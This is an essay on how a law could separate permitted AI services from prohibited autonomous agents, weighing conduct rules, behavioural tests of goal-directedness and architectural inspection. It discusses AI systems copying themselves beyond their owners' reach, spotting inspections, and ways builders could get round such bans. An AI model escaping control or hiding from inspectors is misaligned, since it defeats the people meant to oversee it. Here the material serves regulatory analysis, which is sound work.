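# Drawing an enforceable legal line between permitted AI services and prohibited autonomous agents

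## AI services, autonomous agents and what a legal line has to do

An AI service is a computer system that performs a bounded task on request, such as translating a letter, and then stops. An AI agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions toward a goal, with some independence from people. An agent asked to fill a conference hall might write the invitations, send them, read the replies and book the caterer. Several researchers who fear that people will lose control of very capable AI want to keep AI services but stop the development of some or all agents.

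Such a prohibition needs a definition that a court, inspector or treaty partner can apply to an actual product, and the industry has not supplied one. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, surveyed the research and found no standard meaning for "agent". OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, defines agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which on a literal reading covers the letter translator. Its competitor Anthropic reserves the word for systems in which the AI directs its own process and use of tools, which excludes the translator.

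### Bounded tasks and open-ended goals

The fullest case for a world of AI services is K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Drexler writes that services typically deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His model example is translation, where the system receives a text, returns a translation and stops. A very good translator may need to know a lot of history, psychology and chemistry, but that knowledge does not give it projects of its own. Drexler contrasts such services with the "money-maximizer", a highly adaptive agent that someone releases into the world to accumulate money. Its task has no target sum or end date, so staying switched on and acquiring more resources always help.

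Drexler argued that a collection of separate AI services could do whatever a single general agent was supposed to do. When he wrote, many people who studied AI risk assumed that the most useful AI would have to be such an agent, able to improve itself and act in the world on its own account. He reasoned that people want AI for particular jobs, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem, and no one job calls for every ability. An economy also needs a way to produce new services on request, but developing a service is itself a set of separate jobs (design, training, testing, upgrades) that AI can take over one at a time. AI could therefore speed up its own improvement without a self-modifying agent. He also thought this approach would be safer, because each released version stays fixed, testers can examine it before release, and independent systems can check one another's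 work.

Drexler counted self-driving cars and other task-bound agents among the service providers, but he thought open-ended agents were dispensable. He wrote that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe general agents, and he expected people to build such general agents unless somebody actively prevented it.

Drexler's picture is partly out of date. Writing between 2016 and 2018, he expected broad ability to come from many specialised components. Companies have since trained single models that translate, write code and plan a journey, and the same model can power both a translation page and an agent with access to a bank account. A bounded service is still a sensible product, but an inspector can no longer tell it from an agent by checking what kind of model it runs on.

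### Four dimensions that come apart

"Agency" covers several properties, and a system can have a lot of one and little of another. Four of them matter most in drafting a law.

*Autonomy* is how far a system acts without a person deciding or approving each step. A bot that bids in online auctions is highly autonomous, since nobody approves the individual bids, but it can do nothing except bid in those auctions. Physicist Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) lists the bidding bot among the least problematic AI systems.

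A system's *planning horizon* is how far into the future its actions aim to produce results. An AI service that designs a spacecraft for a team of engineers has to consider what will happen ten years into the mission, but it does nothing more after handing over the drawings. It therefore has a long planning horizon and almost no autonomy.

*Persistence* is whether a system keeps running, or keeps its memory and goals, between requests. A system can be persistent without planning ahead. Around 250 BC, Ktesibios of Alexandria built a water clock with a regulator that held the flow constant. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) counts it as a precursor of artificial agents. Such a clock runs as long as it has water and corrects itself without anyone's approval, but it has no planning horizon.

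*Scope* is the range of tasks, tools and environments in which a system can act. A chat program that answers questions about tax, cookery and Latin verse has a wide scope, but if it has no tools and forgets each conversation, it has no persistence and almost no autonomy. Scope depends on what a system can do, not what it knows. Otherwise Drexler's translator, which has broad knowledge but only translates, would fail the test.

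This list is not definitive. Lassiter and Bent use five dimensions, including learning and adaptation, but any such list has the same problem. A law based on persistence alone would cover thermostats, and one based on autonomy alone would cover the auction bot. A drafter might therefore require all four dimensions together, since the money-maximizer scores high on each. But a manufacturer could then avoid the law by making a system that falls short on any one of them, and the easiest way is probably to wipe the system's memory every night.

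### Model, scaffold and system

A *model* is a trained network that turns inputs into outputs. It is a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts until the network does its tasks well. A language model takes in text and returns text. A *scaffold* is the ordinary software that runs the model in a loop, feeds its outputs back to it, and gives it memory and tools such as a web browser. A *system* is the model together with its scaffold, tools, permissions and settings, as used in practice.

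Very little code can separate a service from an agent, and both may use the same model. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with code fragments. In the simplest, the software only prints the model's answer on the screen. In the fragment for a multi-step agent, the software keeps executing the next step as long as the model's output indicates that it should continue.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues concede the same about the non-agentic system they propose as a safe alternative in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). A user could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, and outside software could carry out each answer. The user might even do this inadvertently.

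Legislators therefore have to choose whether to regulate models, scaffolds or systems. A law about models would apply to a small number of companies, because training the most capable models takes enormous computing resources, but a model on its own may not be an agent. Scaffolds contribute much of the agency, but a law about them would have to police short programs that any competent programmer can write at home. Systems are the right object to regulate, but a system changes whenever someone grants it a new permission, and that person may be a customer who has never heard of the law.

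### Where the proposals put the line

Aguirre draws the line at the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence, which he defines as full artificial general intelligence, or AGI. He argues that the most acute risks arise only where all three are present. A self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, would remain permitted under ordinary regulation, as would a highly intelligent general system that only answers questions. Developers of systems with all three properties would need government approval before training and would face strict liability, meaning that they pay for harm without anyone having to prove fault.

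Aguirre would ban outright only systems that exceed a fixed amount of computation, either 10<sup>27</sup> arithmetical operations in training or 10<sup>20</sup> per second in use. He does not rely on the three properties alone, admitting, "Hard lines and definitions here are more difficult". Even a committed advocate of a legal line therefore chose a measurable limit when he wanted one that inspectors could enforce.

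Bengio and colleagues want developers to build a system they call "Scientist AI". One part generates theories that explain the available data. The other takes a question and a candidate answer, and returns the probability that the answer is true. It keeps no state between queries and has no lasting goals. Bengio and colleagues identify three pillars of agency: intelligence, affordances (the means to act on the world) and goal-directedness. Their design keeps the intelligence, cuts the affordances to a minimum and aims to eliminate the goal-directedness. The proposal is a research plan rather than a draft statute, although they say legislation and treaties must accompany it.

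Goal-directedness would be a very fine-grained legal test. On their account, a classifier that only learns to predict has no goal, while one whose designers give double weight to one category has a preference. A hospital's tumour detector, tuned to avoid missing cancers, would then be slightly goal-directed, though no legislature would want to ban it.

Mitchell and colleagues, who work at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, draw their line at the top of a five-level scale of autonomy. They oppose "fully autonomous" agents, which they define as systems that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints. At lower levels, developers control what code the agent can reach and can, for instance, block it from contacting outsiders. An agent that writes and runs new code can create breaches that its developers did not foresee. They think semi-autonomous systems, over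 which people keep some control, offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

The self-driving car shows how much these positions differ. It passes Aguirre's test because it is narrow, and Mitchell's as long as it does not write its own software. It is plainly an agent in Bengio and colleagues' terms, though they count narrowness among the ways to make an agent less dangerous.

### What a ban would give up

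Many developers would object that agents are the useful systems and that banning them would lose much of the benefit. Human attention is scarce, and a service that asks for instructions after every step leaves a person to do the coordination, which may be most of the work. Mitchell and colleagues report a more ambitious version of the argument, in which highly autonomous AI makes up for human error and helps solve climate change and hunger.

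Their own comparison of benefits and drawbacks gives the objection some support. They find that an AI system becomes more helpful with each increase in autonomy because it needs less guidance, and that efficiency can also rise if the system is accurate. Yet they conclude that full autonomy has "no clear benefit". These findings are hard to reconcile unless the gains stop just below full autonomy, and the paper offers no measurements to show that.

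Aguirre replies that humanity "may lose surprisingly little". Some of the most impressive AI is narrow. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a hundred-thousandth as much computation to build as the language model GPT-4. He argues that if biologists have such tools, medicine will advance quickly without a data centre full of artificial biologists. He grants that some cures would arrive later and calls this a real loss, but thinks the delay is worth accepting because people can always decide to build AGI afterwards.

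Drexler's reply that open-ended agents add nothing services could not provide is more convincing for society as a whole than for an individual owner. Someone who wants more money, and does not much care how it is made, would never have to think of the next request if they had a money-maximizing agent, and no set of services offers that. This private benefit would push people to evade any ban, however little the public lost by it.

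None of these authors measures the loss, which must depend on where the line is drawn. A ban on taking many steps without approval would remove much of what customers want agents for. Banning goals that have no limit and no end date would remove far less, but compliance would be much harder to check.

### Speed limits and reasonable driving

For a prohibition to be enforceable, people must be able to tell in advance what it forbids, an inspector must be able to detect a breach, and the forbidden class must match the danger. Legal scholars have long discussed these demands as a choice between rules and standards. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives the 65-mile-an-hour speed limit as an example of a rule, in which one fact triggers one definite legal result, whereas "drive reasonably" is a standard.

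Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes rules from standards by when the law gets its content. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a court settles the content of a standard afterwards, for example when it decides whether a driver was being reasonable. Rules take more work to write and standards take more work each time someone applies one, so rules tend to be the better choice where the same conduct recurs often. Kaplow treats complexity as a separate question, since a rule can be elaborate, with different speed limits for lorries, rain and school hours.

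In 1983 Colin Diver, a scholar of administrative law, proposed three tests of a well-made rule. It should be *transparent*, meaning that everyone understands its words in the same way; *accessible*, meaning that people can apply it to a real case without undue effort; and *congruent*, meaning that it produces the behaviour the lawmaker wanted. A speed limit is very transparent and accessible, thanks to road signs and radar guns, but only moderately congruent. It is over-inclusive because it prohibits driving at 70 on an empty, dry road at dawn, and under-inclusive because it allows driving at 60 in fog. A rule to "drive reasonably" is more congruent but less transparent and accessible.

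Diver's example was the American rule that required airline pilots to retire at sixty. Age is easy to check but a crude guide to fitness. A ban on pilots who pose an "unreasonable risk" would fit the rule's purpose better, but pilots could not be sure whether it covered them. A detailed table of medical readings might be both precise and well fitted to the purpose, but laborious to apply.

"No AI system may pursue open-ended goals" is a standard, like "drive reasonably". Developers could only guess what it prohibits until a court decided a case, which would happen after the event. A decision would be of little use after the irreversible loss of control that Bengio and colleagues have in mind, and this is a strong reason to prefer a rule.

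Suppose the law forbids any system to take more than fifty actions without human approval. An inspector could check compliance by counting actions in a log, but the rule would prohibit a program that renames two hundred photographs and allow one that empties a bank account in three actions. Developers could also evade the rule by ending each run at the fiftieth action and starting another.

The fact that agency comes in degrees does not by itself rule out a legal line. Speed comes in degrees too, and a limit of 65 is arbitrary but enforceable, because speed is a single quantity that police can measure. Agency is harder to regulate because it has several dimensions and no agreed way to measure any of them. Aguirre proposes caps on computation, which can be measured, but such caps are less congruent with the rule's purpose. He himself calls computation "a proxy for capability, which is then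 a proxy for risk". Better algorithms also achieve the same capability with less computation each year, so a cap that nobody lowers will miss more and more of what it was meant to stop.

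## Defining a prohibited agent by what it does

A legislature could leave agency undefined and forbid particular conduct instead. The statute would list things that no AI system may do without a person's approval, such as running unattended for more than 24 hours, spending more than a set sum, copying itself to another computer, taking an irreversible action, or going beyond what its owner authorised. A court would only have to establish what the system did, not whether it is an agent.

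Some of these items make better rules than others. Spending is the easiest to check because the bank has its own record of every payment. Running time is nearly as easy once the statute defines "unattended", including whether a system still counts as unattended if somebody glances at a dashboard once a day. For copying, the drafter must decide which part of the system matters, since the model carries most of the capability and the scaffold is only a few pages of code. "Irreversible" is closer to a standard, to be judged case by case, because a deleted file can be recovered only if somebody kept a backup. Authorisation depends on what the owner wrote down beforehand, so a system whose owner carelessly permits everything can never exceed its authorisation.

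### From a log entry to liability

Suppose the law forbids any AI system to pay out more than €1,000 in a day without a person's approval, and a firm's purchasing system buys €1,400 of printer ink overnight. For each action, the scaffold logs the time, the tool the model used, the order details and the account charged. An inspector adds up the day's payments and checks the log for a person's approval. If there is none, the system has broken the rule.

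The next step is to decide who is liable. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that "agency" means something different in computer science than in law and economics. In the common law, an agent is someone who acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and both can be sued. A court cannot fine or imprison software, so the statute has to name a person or company: the firm that ran the system, the supplier of the scaffold or the developer of the model. The firm is the natural choice here because it gave the system access to the account. It may object that it never asked the system to buy so much ink. That is no defence under strict liability, but under a fault standard the prosecutor would have to show that the firm was at least careless. Strict liability suits a spending cap fairly well, since the firm could have set the same limit at its bank.

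A conduct rule has the great strength of applying however the system works. A developer can't escape it by replacing one large model with six small ones or moving the memory into a separate database. Evading it requires changing what the system does, for instance by splitting a payment between two systems that pay €700 each. American banking law addresses a similar tactic. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and Congress made it a crime to split a transaction to avoid the report. An AI statute could copy that provision, but the court would then have to determine someone's purpose again.

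Both the logs and the list have weaknesses. The party with the most to lose usually keeps the log, and few actions leave an independent trace as payments do, so the law would have to require record-keeping. The list will be both under-inclusive and over-inclusive. The €1,000 cap misses a system that persuades an employee to make the payment and, if "AI system" is defined broadly, catches a payroll program that pays three hundred employees every month. A drafter might therefore prefer a behavioural test of agency itself, and researchers have proposed three.

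### Two explanations of the same path

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that people predict things in different ways. Newton's laws predict the path of a falling stone, and assuming that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't improve the prediction. But people can predict the moves of a program that plays the board game Go much more easily by assuming that it wants to win than by studying its millions of internal numbers. The paper turns this idea into a calculation that compares a "device" hypothesis, in which the system reacts to inputs by fixed rules, with an "agent" hypothesis, in which it picks actions that serve a goal and sometimes makes mistakes. The hypothesis that gave the observed actions a higher probability gains support.

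Here is a small example with invented numbers. A robot makes five moves across a room and arrives at its charger. The agent hypothesis gave each of those moves a probability of 0.9, and the device hypothesis gave each 0.5. The probability of all five moves is then 0.9<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.59, on the agent hypothesis and 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.03, on the device hypothesis. If the two hypotheses were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

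0.59 ÷ (0.59 + 0.03) ≈ 0.95,

so the robot is an agent with a probability of about 95%. An inspector who began by thinking that only one robot in a hundred is an agent would get about 16% from the same five moves.

Orseau and colleagues gave the hypotheses equal starting odds and tested the method on a simulated grid, where an experimenter could steer a triangle among four coloured balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the odds were about 940 to 1 in favour of "agent". When it ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one in favour of "device". The method still classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

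In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. The device hypothesis predicted this path better than the hypothesis of an agent with a single fixed goal. But an agent hypothesis that allowed the goal to change predicted it far better than the device hypothesis. Two honest expert witnesses could therefore reach opposite verdicts about the same log if only one of them allowed for changing goals.

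Orseau and colleagues follow Dennett in placing the thermostat "on the knife edge" between agent and non-agent. "Start heating when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the chosen temperature" are about equally simple descriptions. If both also predict the same behaviour, the probability of agency stays at 50% however long the inspector watches, and a small change in the starting assumptions would lead the inspector to classify the thermostat as an agent.

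### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that agents are systems that would adapt their policy, or rule for choosing actions, if their actions affected the world differently. The paper's example is a mouse in the middle of three squares, with cheese on the right nine times out of ten. If somebody moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse learns of the change, the mouse starts going left. A rock may happen to fit a pipe perfectly, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider. This test requires an experiment as well as observation, so it can identify a system that does the ideal thing by accident.

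The thermostat by itself fails this test. If an engineer rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the installed thermostat keeps behaving the same way. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. Similarly, they consider the training process of many trained systems to be an agent, but generally not the finished policy, which no longer changes. A ban based on this test could therefore cover the training run but not the product.

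Language models complicate this definition because their internal numbers are usually fixed after training, yet a capable model can change which button it presses after reading in its instructions that the "delete" button now saves files. Many current systems would therefore probably meet the definition. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) builds on it for AI systems, under the name "functional agency".

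Kenton and colleagues tested their procedure on worked diagrams rather than live systems, and proved that it identifies agents correctly if certain assumptions hold. In one of their examples, which violates an assumption, a person and a robot assistant share the same goal, and the procedure merges them into a single agent. This is a serious gap for a law about AI assistants, because companies design them to pursue their customers' goals.

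### A score instead of a verdict

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a number. They begin with a utility function, which assigns a value to each outcome and so represents a possible goal. They then work out how a system with that goal would behave at every level of competence, assuming that its behaviour is otherwise as random as possible, and keep the version that best predicts the real system. In plain terms:

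goal-directedness = (average log-probability of the system's choices under the best goal-based prediction) − (average log-probability of the same choices under blind guessing).

Suppose a mouse can go left or right and moves towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction of its moves scores −0.50 and a coin toss scores −0.69. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets 0.69, the maximum for one two-way choice, and so does a mouse that always runs away from the cheese, because its behaviour is just as systematic. A mouse that moves at random gets zero.

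The researchers tested the measure in CliffWorld, a simulated grid of forty squares with a cliff and a gusty wind. The score fell towards zero as they mixed more random moves into the policy. The score for reaching the target also fell, from 37.8 to 18.9, when they enlarged the target from one square to four, although the policy was the best possible in both cases. Reaching a larger target is weaker evidence that the system was aiming for it, so a dangerous system with an easy goal could get a low score.

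A statute would have trouble setting a threshold for MacDermott and colleagues' score, because the maximum score grows with the number of choices, from 0.69 for one two-way choice to 6.9 for ten. The law would have to fix how long the inspector watches or adjust the score for it. A log of the system's behavior is also not enough to calculate the score, which requires running other policies in the same environment. For the purchasing system, that means building a working simulation of the firm and its suppliers.

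### Tests on language models

Since 2025, researchers have applied related measures to language models, mostly in small artificial worlds. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tried to separate effort from ability. They tested eight models, all now old, on the parts of a block-stacking job, such as estimating a block's height from unreliable measurements. From those results they calculated how well each model could do the whole job if it fully used its abilities, then measured how much of the gap between random performance and that level it closed. Most models fell short of that level, and all of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only one part of a larger job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but continued without taking them.

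This would be easy to game as a legal test. When Everitt and colleagues told a model that its answer did not matter, its performance fell, so a developer could lower a model's score by putting the same statement in its instructions. The test also covers only goals that somebody gives the model, not any it acquired in training.

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, navigate grids to reach a target. They also trained separate programs to reconstruct, from the model's internal activity, where it located itself and the target. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on this reconstructed map. The model may therefore have been pursuing the target with an inaccurate map, but an observer who saw only its moves might conclude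 that it was not pursuing the target. When the grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of runs, which an observer might mistake for a second goal.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* that the same model did not behave much like a simple goal-seeker. They inferred from its moves how much it valued each position, then used those values to predict its moves in cases they had held back. They predicted 29% of moves correctly using the model's internal activity from before it reasoned about the move, and 45% using activity from afterwards. Guessing among the four possible moves would give 25%. Even the better predictions were wrong more than half the time, so few courts would convict on them.

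Experiments in the spirit of Kenton and colleagues look more usable. *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (2026) describes a test in which researchers change the fact that should decide an action and check whether the action changes too. They also change irrelevant details and check that the action stays the same. An inspector could run this test on a product without knowing how the product works. The paper explicitly does not claim that a model that passes has agency.

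A law should probably not depend on whether a system pursues goals *of its own*, because a defendant could always argue that the goals came from the prompt. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) argues that when a model deceives people in an experiment, a goal supplied from outside can fully explain the behaviour. According to the paper, no known experiment on deception has established that a model has agency of its own.

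### Who chooses the variables

All three formal measures depend on choices someone makes before the calculation starts. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure may label the same thing a decision or a mere event depending on what else is in the diagram. MacDermott and colleagues note that any system with a fixed response to each situation gets the maximum score if the "goal" is to produce its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes reveals little. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues more generally that whether something is an agent depends on where the observer draws its boundary, which causes they consider, and what they accept as a goal and as adaptation.

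*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. One problem it raises is how to tell a goal from a more detailed version of it. This directly affects the proposed ban, which targets goals with no end point. A program with the goal of making money and one with the goal of making money until Friday may behave identically until Friday. The paper also points out that measures built for one agent in a passive environment fail when several agents respond to one another, as trading programs do.

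*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this relativism makes agency a property of the observer's perspective, when it ought to be a property of the system. A legislature could write one set of variables, hypotheses and starting odds into the statute without settling this dispute, much as drink-driving laws set a blood-alcohol limit without defining drunkenness. That would make the test predictable. But a blood-alcohol limit works because alcohol impairs nearly everyone in a similar way, and no comparable evidence yet links any of these scores to the harm an AI system does.

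### Acting after the fact

The most serious objection to a behavioural definition is that it usually takes effect after the prohibited act. If a system has already copied itself to computers that nobody can trace, fining its owner does not remove the copies.

Defenders can reply that much criminal law also acts after the fact. The law against murder deters people through the prospect of punishment, even though it can't physically stop them. Criminal law can also punish conduct before the harm is complete. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential American template for criminal statutes, someone who takes a "substantial step" towards a crime with the necessary intent is guilty of an attempt even if the crime fails. Drink-driving is an offence even when the driver gets home safely. An AI statute can likewise forbid conduct that comes well before the damage, for example by setting a 24-hour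 limit on unattended running.

This reply works for ordinary harms, such as overspending, where the owner can pay and other owners learn from the example. It is weaker for the irreversible loss of control that Bengio and colleagues fear, because deterrence depends on being able to punish someone afterwards. The law of attempts does not fit well either, because it requires intent, and an owner whose system tries to copy itself may not have intended it to. The statute would have to make the system's attempt an offence by the owner regardless of intent, or at least require the owner to shut the system down.

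An inspector would then have to distinguish an attempt from an accident, since a failed copying command may just come from a badly configured backup. The test that Kenton and colleagues propose could help. The inspector reruns the system in an isolated copy of its environment, where the command no longer sends anything outside. A simple backup routine repeats the command, while a system that is trying to get out looks for another route unless it detects the test.

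## Defining a prohibited agent by how it is built

A law can also define a prohibited agent by how it is built. The statute would name certain parts or training methods and forbid systems that use them, alone or in combination. An inspector could then read the code, settings and training records before anyone switches the system on.

NIST, the US government's standards agency, has already described agents by how they are built, though not in a law. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes them as at least one generative model plus scaffolding software that gives the model tools. The request covered only systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and it excluded chatbots that nobody has set up to act autonomously. Because NIST was only gathering information, nobody had to rule on whether borderline products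 fit the description.

### What an inspector would look for

The obvious part for a statute to name is the loop in which the scaffold runs the model's text as a command, adds the result to the next input and starts again. An inspector would look in the code for this loop and for the limit on how many times it repeats. The statute has to specify that something outside the model acts on the output. A language model writes a small piece of text at a time, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next, so "a loop that feeds a model's output back as its input" would cover every language model.

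To check for tools that write to outside systems, the inspector would read the list of tools and then the passwords and access keys they use. The keys are better evidence than the list, because a tool named "look up customer" can alter the customer's record if its database key permits writing. Authority to start other agents appears as a function that launches a new run, with or without a cap on how many. Lasting memory may appear as a database, a folder or a setting.

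An inspector cannot tell from the scaffold, the software built around a model, whether the model was trained by reinforcement learning on long tasks. In this kind of training, a model attempts a task many times and the training software strengthens whatever led to high scores. The finished model is a file of numbers that does not record how it was trained, so the inspector would need the developer's training records, which the firm using the model may never have seen.

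Regulators could do some of this work remotely by scanning the tools that many builders publish. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) draws on 177,000 tools written for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to other software, and treats such scanning as an early warning. For example, a tool that gave agents a wallet at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub in January 2025, three months before the official version. Scanning misses private tools, which probably include many that regulators would most want to see.

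### Scoring autonomy without running the agent

*Measuring AI agent autonomy* (Cihon, Stein and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of inspection on AutoGen, a popular open-source framework for building agents. It scores five attributes, each on a three-level scale. Two concern impact (the actions a system can take and the environment it runs in) and three concern oversight. Most of the evidence comes from a few settings in the code.

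| Attribute | What the inspector reads | Least autonomous | Most autonomous | Agreement between raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Setting for running code | Switched off, conversation only | Not switched off | 0.30 |
| Environment | Settings for isolation and web browsing | Isolated, no browser | Not isolated | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Cap on rounds or automatic replies | One at most | No cap | 0.67 |
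| Human in the loop | Setting for human input | Always | Never | 0.65 |
| Observability | Logs and displays | Display for the user | No logs | 0.47 |

Three researchers scored ten applications for autonomy. Their overall agreement was 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Eight applications got the highest autonomy score for actions, seven for environment, and seven for human involvement. Only three had no cap on the exchanges between their agents.

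The raters agreed least about actions, which would matter most for a prohibition. Cihon and colleagues explain that developers write their own tools or add a second framework, and an inspector can't tell from AutoGen's settings what those can do. Human involvement is also hard to judge from the settings. One agent may chat with the user while several others work without consulting anybody, and an inspector would still find a human in the loop. It is also unclear whether a system that asks permission after several searches is more autonomous than one that asks at every mouse click.

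An application gets the top score for actions if its code lacks a line turning code execution off. The inspector therefore has to know what the framework does by default, which may change in the next version. But defaults could be useful to a regulator. Most of the developers kept AutoGen's defaults, although one application, Composio, consistently overrode the one that confines code to a sealed-off container. More than 2,300 projects depended on AutoGen at the time, so a rule about the defaults of a few frameworks could make many careless builders' applications safer, though it would not stop a determined builder.

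Code inspection costs little and avoids the risk of running a dangerous agent, but it misses behaviour that emerges only in use. Cihon and colleagues also left goals out of the score because they depend on the model and how people deploy it. This is a large gap for a ban on open-ended goals, since a user could prompt the agent to "make as much money as you can" after the inspection.

### A break or a matter of degree

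Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, think that scoring autonomy by degrees is a mistake. They compared eleven descriptions of agents with the technical documentation of six developers, including Anthropic, Google Cloud and OpenAI. The eleven are a mixed bag, running from the EU's AI Act to guidance from New South Wales and a press release by the Bank of Singapore. Osmond and Jego found four recurring errors:

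- Many descriptions attribute human reasoning to software.
- Two European bodies reserve "agentic AI" for groups of agents, although a single model with a loop and tools can do plenty of damage.
- Several treat stored text as if it were learning.
- The AI Act, NIST's risk framework and Singapore's framework treat autonomy as something that comes in levels.

Those who define agents by how they are built, rather than by their level of autonomy, argue that removing a chat model's human supervisor does not make it an agent. It becomes one when a developer adds a loop that runs it repeatedly. A small, old model with a loop and permission to change a database is therefore an agent, while the most advanced model is not if it only writes text. Because the difference is structural, an inspector could determine whether a system is an agent with a yes-or-no check.

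A yes-or-no test would be convenient for drafters, but this one draws the line in an awkward place. It treats a loop that stops after two passes like one that runs for a month, and a loop that waits for approval before each command like one that never waits. Most of what people fear about agents depends on those differences. Osmond and Jego themselves describe some systems as "highly agentic" and others as having "very limited" agency, which is hard to reconcile with a sharp division between agents and other systems.

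Their proposed definition does not use the break either. It describes an autonomous system that pursues defined goals by perceiving context, planning and carrying out multi-step actions through tools, outside systems and other agents, "with minimal human intervention once objectives are set". It also requires the system to adapt to human feedback and operate within its instructions and guardrails. The definition never mentions the loop, and "minimal" is a matter of degree. The guardrail requirement would seriously weaken a prohibition, because the owner of a system that had escaped its guardrails could argue that it was no longer an agent.

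Osmond and Jego are more persuasive about what regulators should examine. People write the tool permissions, system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model), isolation settings and scaffold code, and an auditor can read them all, even where it is unclear who is responsible for a scaffold built on someone else's model.

### What a system may touch

Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, keep the degrees but put them on two separate scales. The autonomy scale has five levels, from a person commanding each step to a person merely watching. The other scale measures what a system can perceive and affect. They call this "agency", though it is closer to scope, and it also has five levels:

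1. The model works only with material that someone supplies.
2. It has safe local tools, such as a program that finds missing fields in a form.
3. It can read outside sources but not change them.
4. It can make outside changes that are cheap to undo, such as a draft case note.
5. It can make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments and final submissions.

A system moves from level 3 to level 4 or 5 when someone lets it write to a database it could previously only read.

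Rating a system separately on what it can change and on how much it does without approval distinguishes products that a single score would treat alike. One system updates an official record, but only when a clerk tells it to. Another continuously scans new legislation and posts briefings without asking anyone, but cannot alter official records. Safin and Balta consider both workable under strict regulation. They see the highest barriers for a system that files contracts on its own, without anyone approving the individual steps. A prohibition could target only systems that make changes that are hard to undo and do so without approval. An inspector would check which access keys the system holds and which of its actions require a person's approval. Limits built into a tool are good evidence, because the tool rejects a forbidden request whatever the model writes.

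One of Safin and Balta's worked examples suggests why such a rule could be hard to apply. A public-sector organisation wanted a system to sort incoming documents and email each to the right unit. The designers considered having an expert confirm every email, but dropped this step as the sorting became more accurate and kept human review only for uncertain cases. That raised the system's autonomy without any change to the model, so an earlier inspection would have been out of date. Safin and Balta also put the emails at level 4, partly because the recipients can correct a misdirected document. A citizen whose medical letter went to the wrong office might disagree that the mistake was easy to correct, and inspecting the system's code would not settle the question.

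### Harmless loops and hidden ones

The components that a statute might name are common in agent software. Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, inspected 157 popular open-source agent projects. In 148, the model's choices could lead to commands running on the host computer, and 127 could gain new capabilities through plugins and similar extensions. High figures are expected because the researchers selected projects that could take actions, but a ban on systems that run commands would still prohibit 94% of the sample, which includes coding assistants and research tools.

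A definition that requires several parts together can still cover services that nobody is proposing to ban. For example, a shop's customer-service program may look up an order, issue a refund, check that the payment went through and remember the customer next time. Such a program has a loop, a tool that writes to an outside system and lasting memory.

Builders can also replace a prohibited design with another that does the same thing. A developer who isn't allowed to use a loop can schedule a new run every minute that continues from where the last one stopped. An agent that isn't allowed to start other agents can email an address that another agent monitors. A developer barred from using reinforcement learning on long tasks can train a new model to imitate transcripts from a model that was trained that way. An agent with read-only web access can still take some actions, since opening a link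 can confirm an order.

Dai and colleagues found that 152 of the 157 projects already contain several routes to the same capability, and warn that a control on one route may not cover another. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, can act through shell commands, files, a browser and extensions. An approval setting in the code is therefore weak evidence that the agent needs approval in practice, and Dai and colleagues explicitly do not treat a safeguard's presence as proof that it works.

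A drafter could add "or any arrangement with the same effect". This would close the gaps but lose much of the certainty that makes a definition based on architecture attractive. Functional wording can also cover more than intended, as governments found when they regulated intrusion software.

### A rule against persistent memory

A statute might forbid any AI system from having "persistent memory", because a system that forgets everything after each job should find it hard to pursue a project for months.

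Some breaches would be easy to find. A developer switches on Anthropic's *Memory tool* with one line of configuration that contains the word "memory", and an inspector can search for that line. But the tool only handles files. The model sends commands to view, create, edit, rename or delete a file, and the customer's own software runs them. If the developer deletes the line, gives the model an ordinary file editor and tells it to keep notes, the system has much the same memory, but the inspector's search won't find it.

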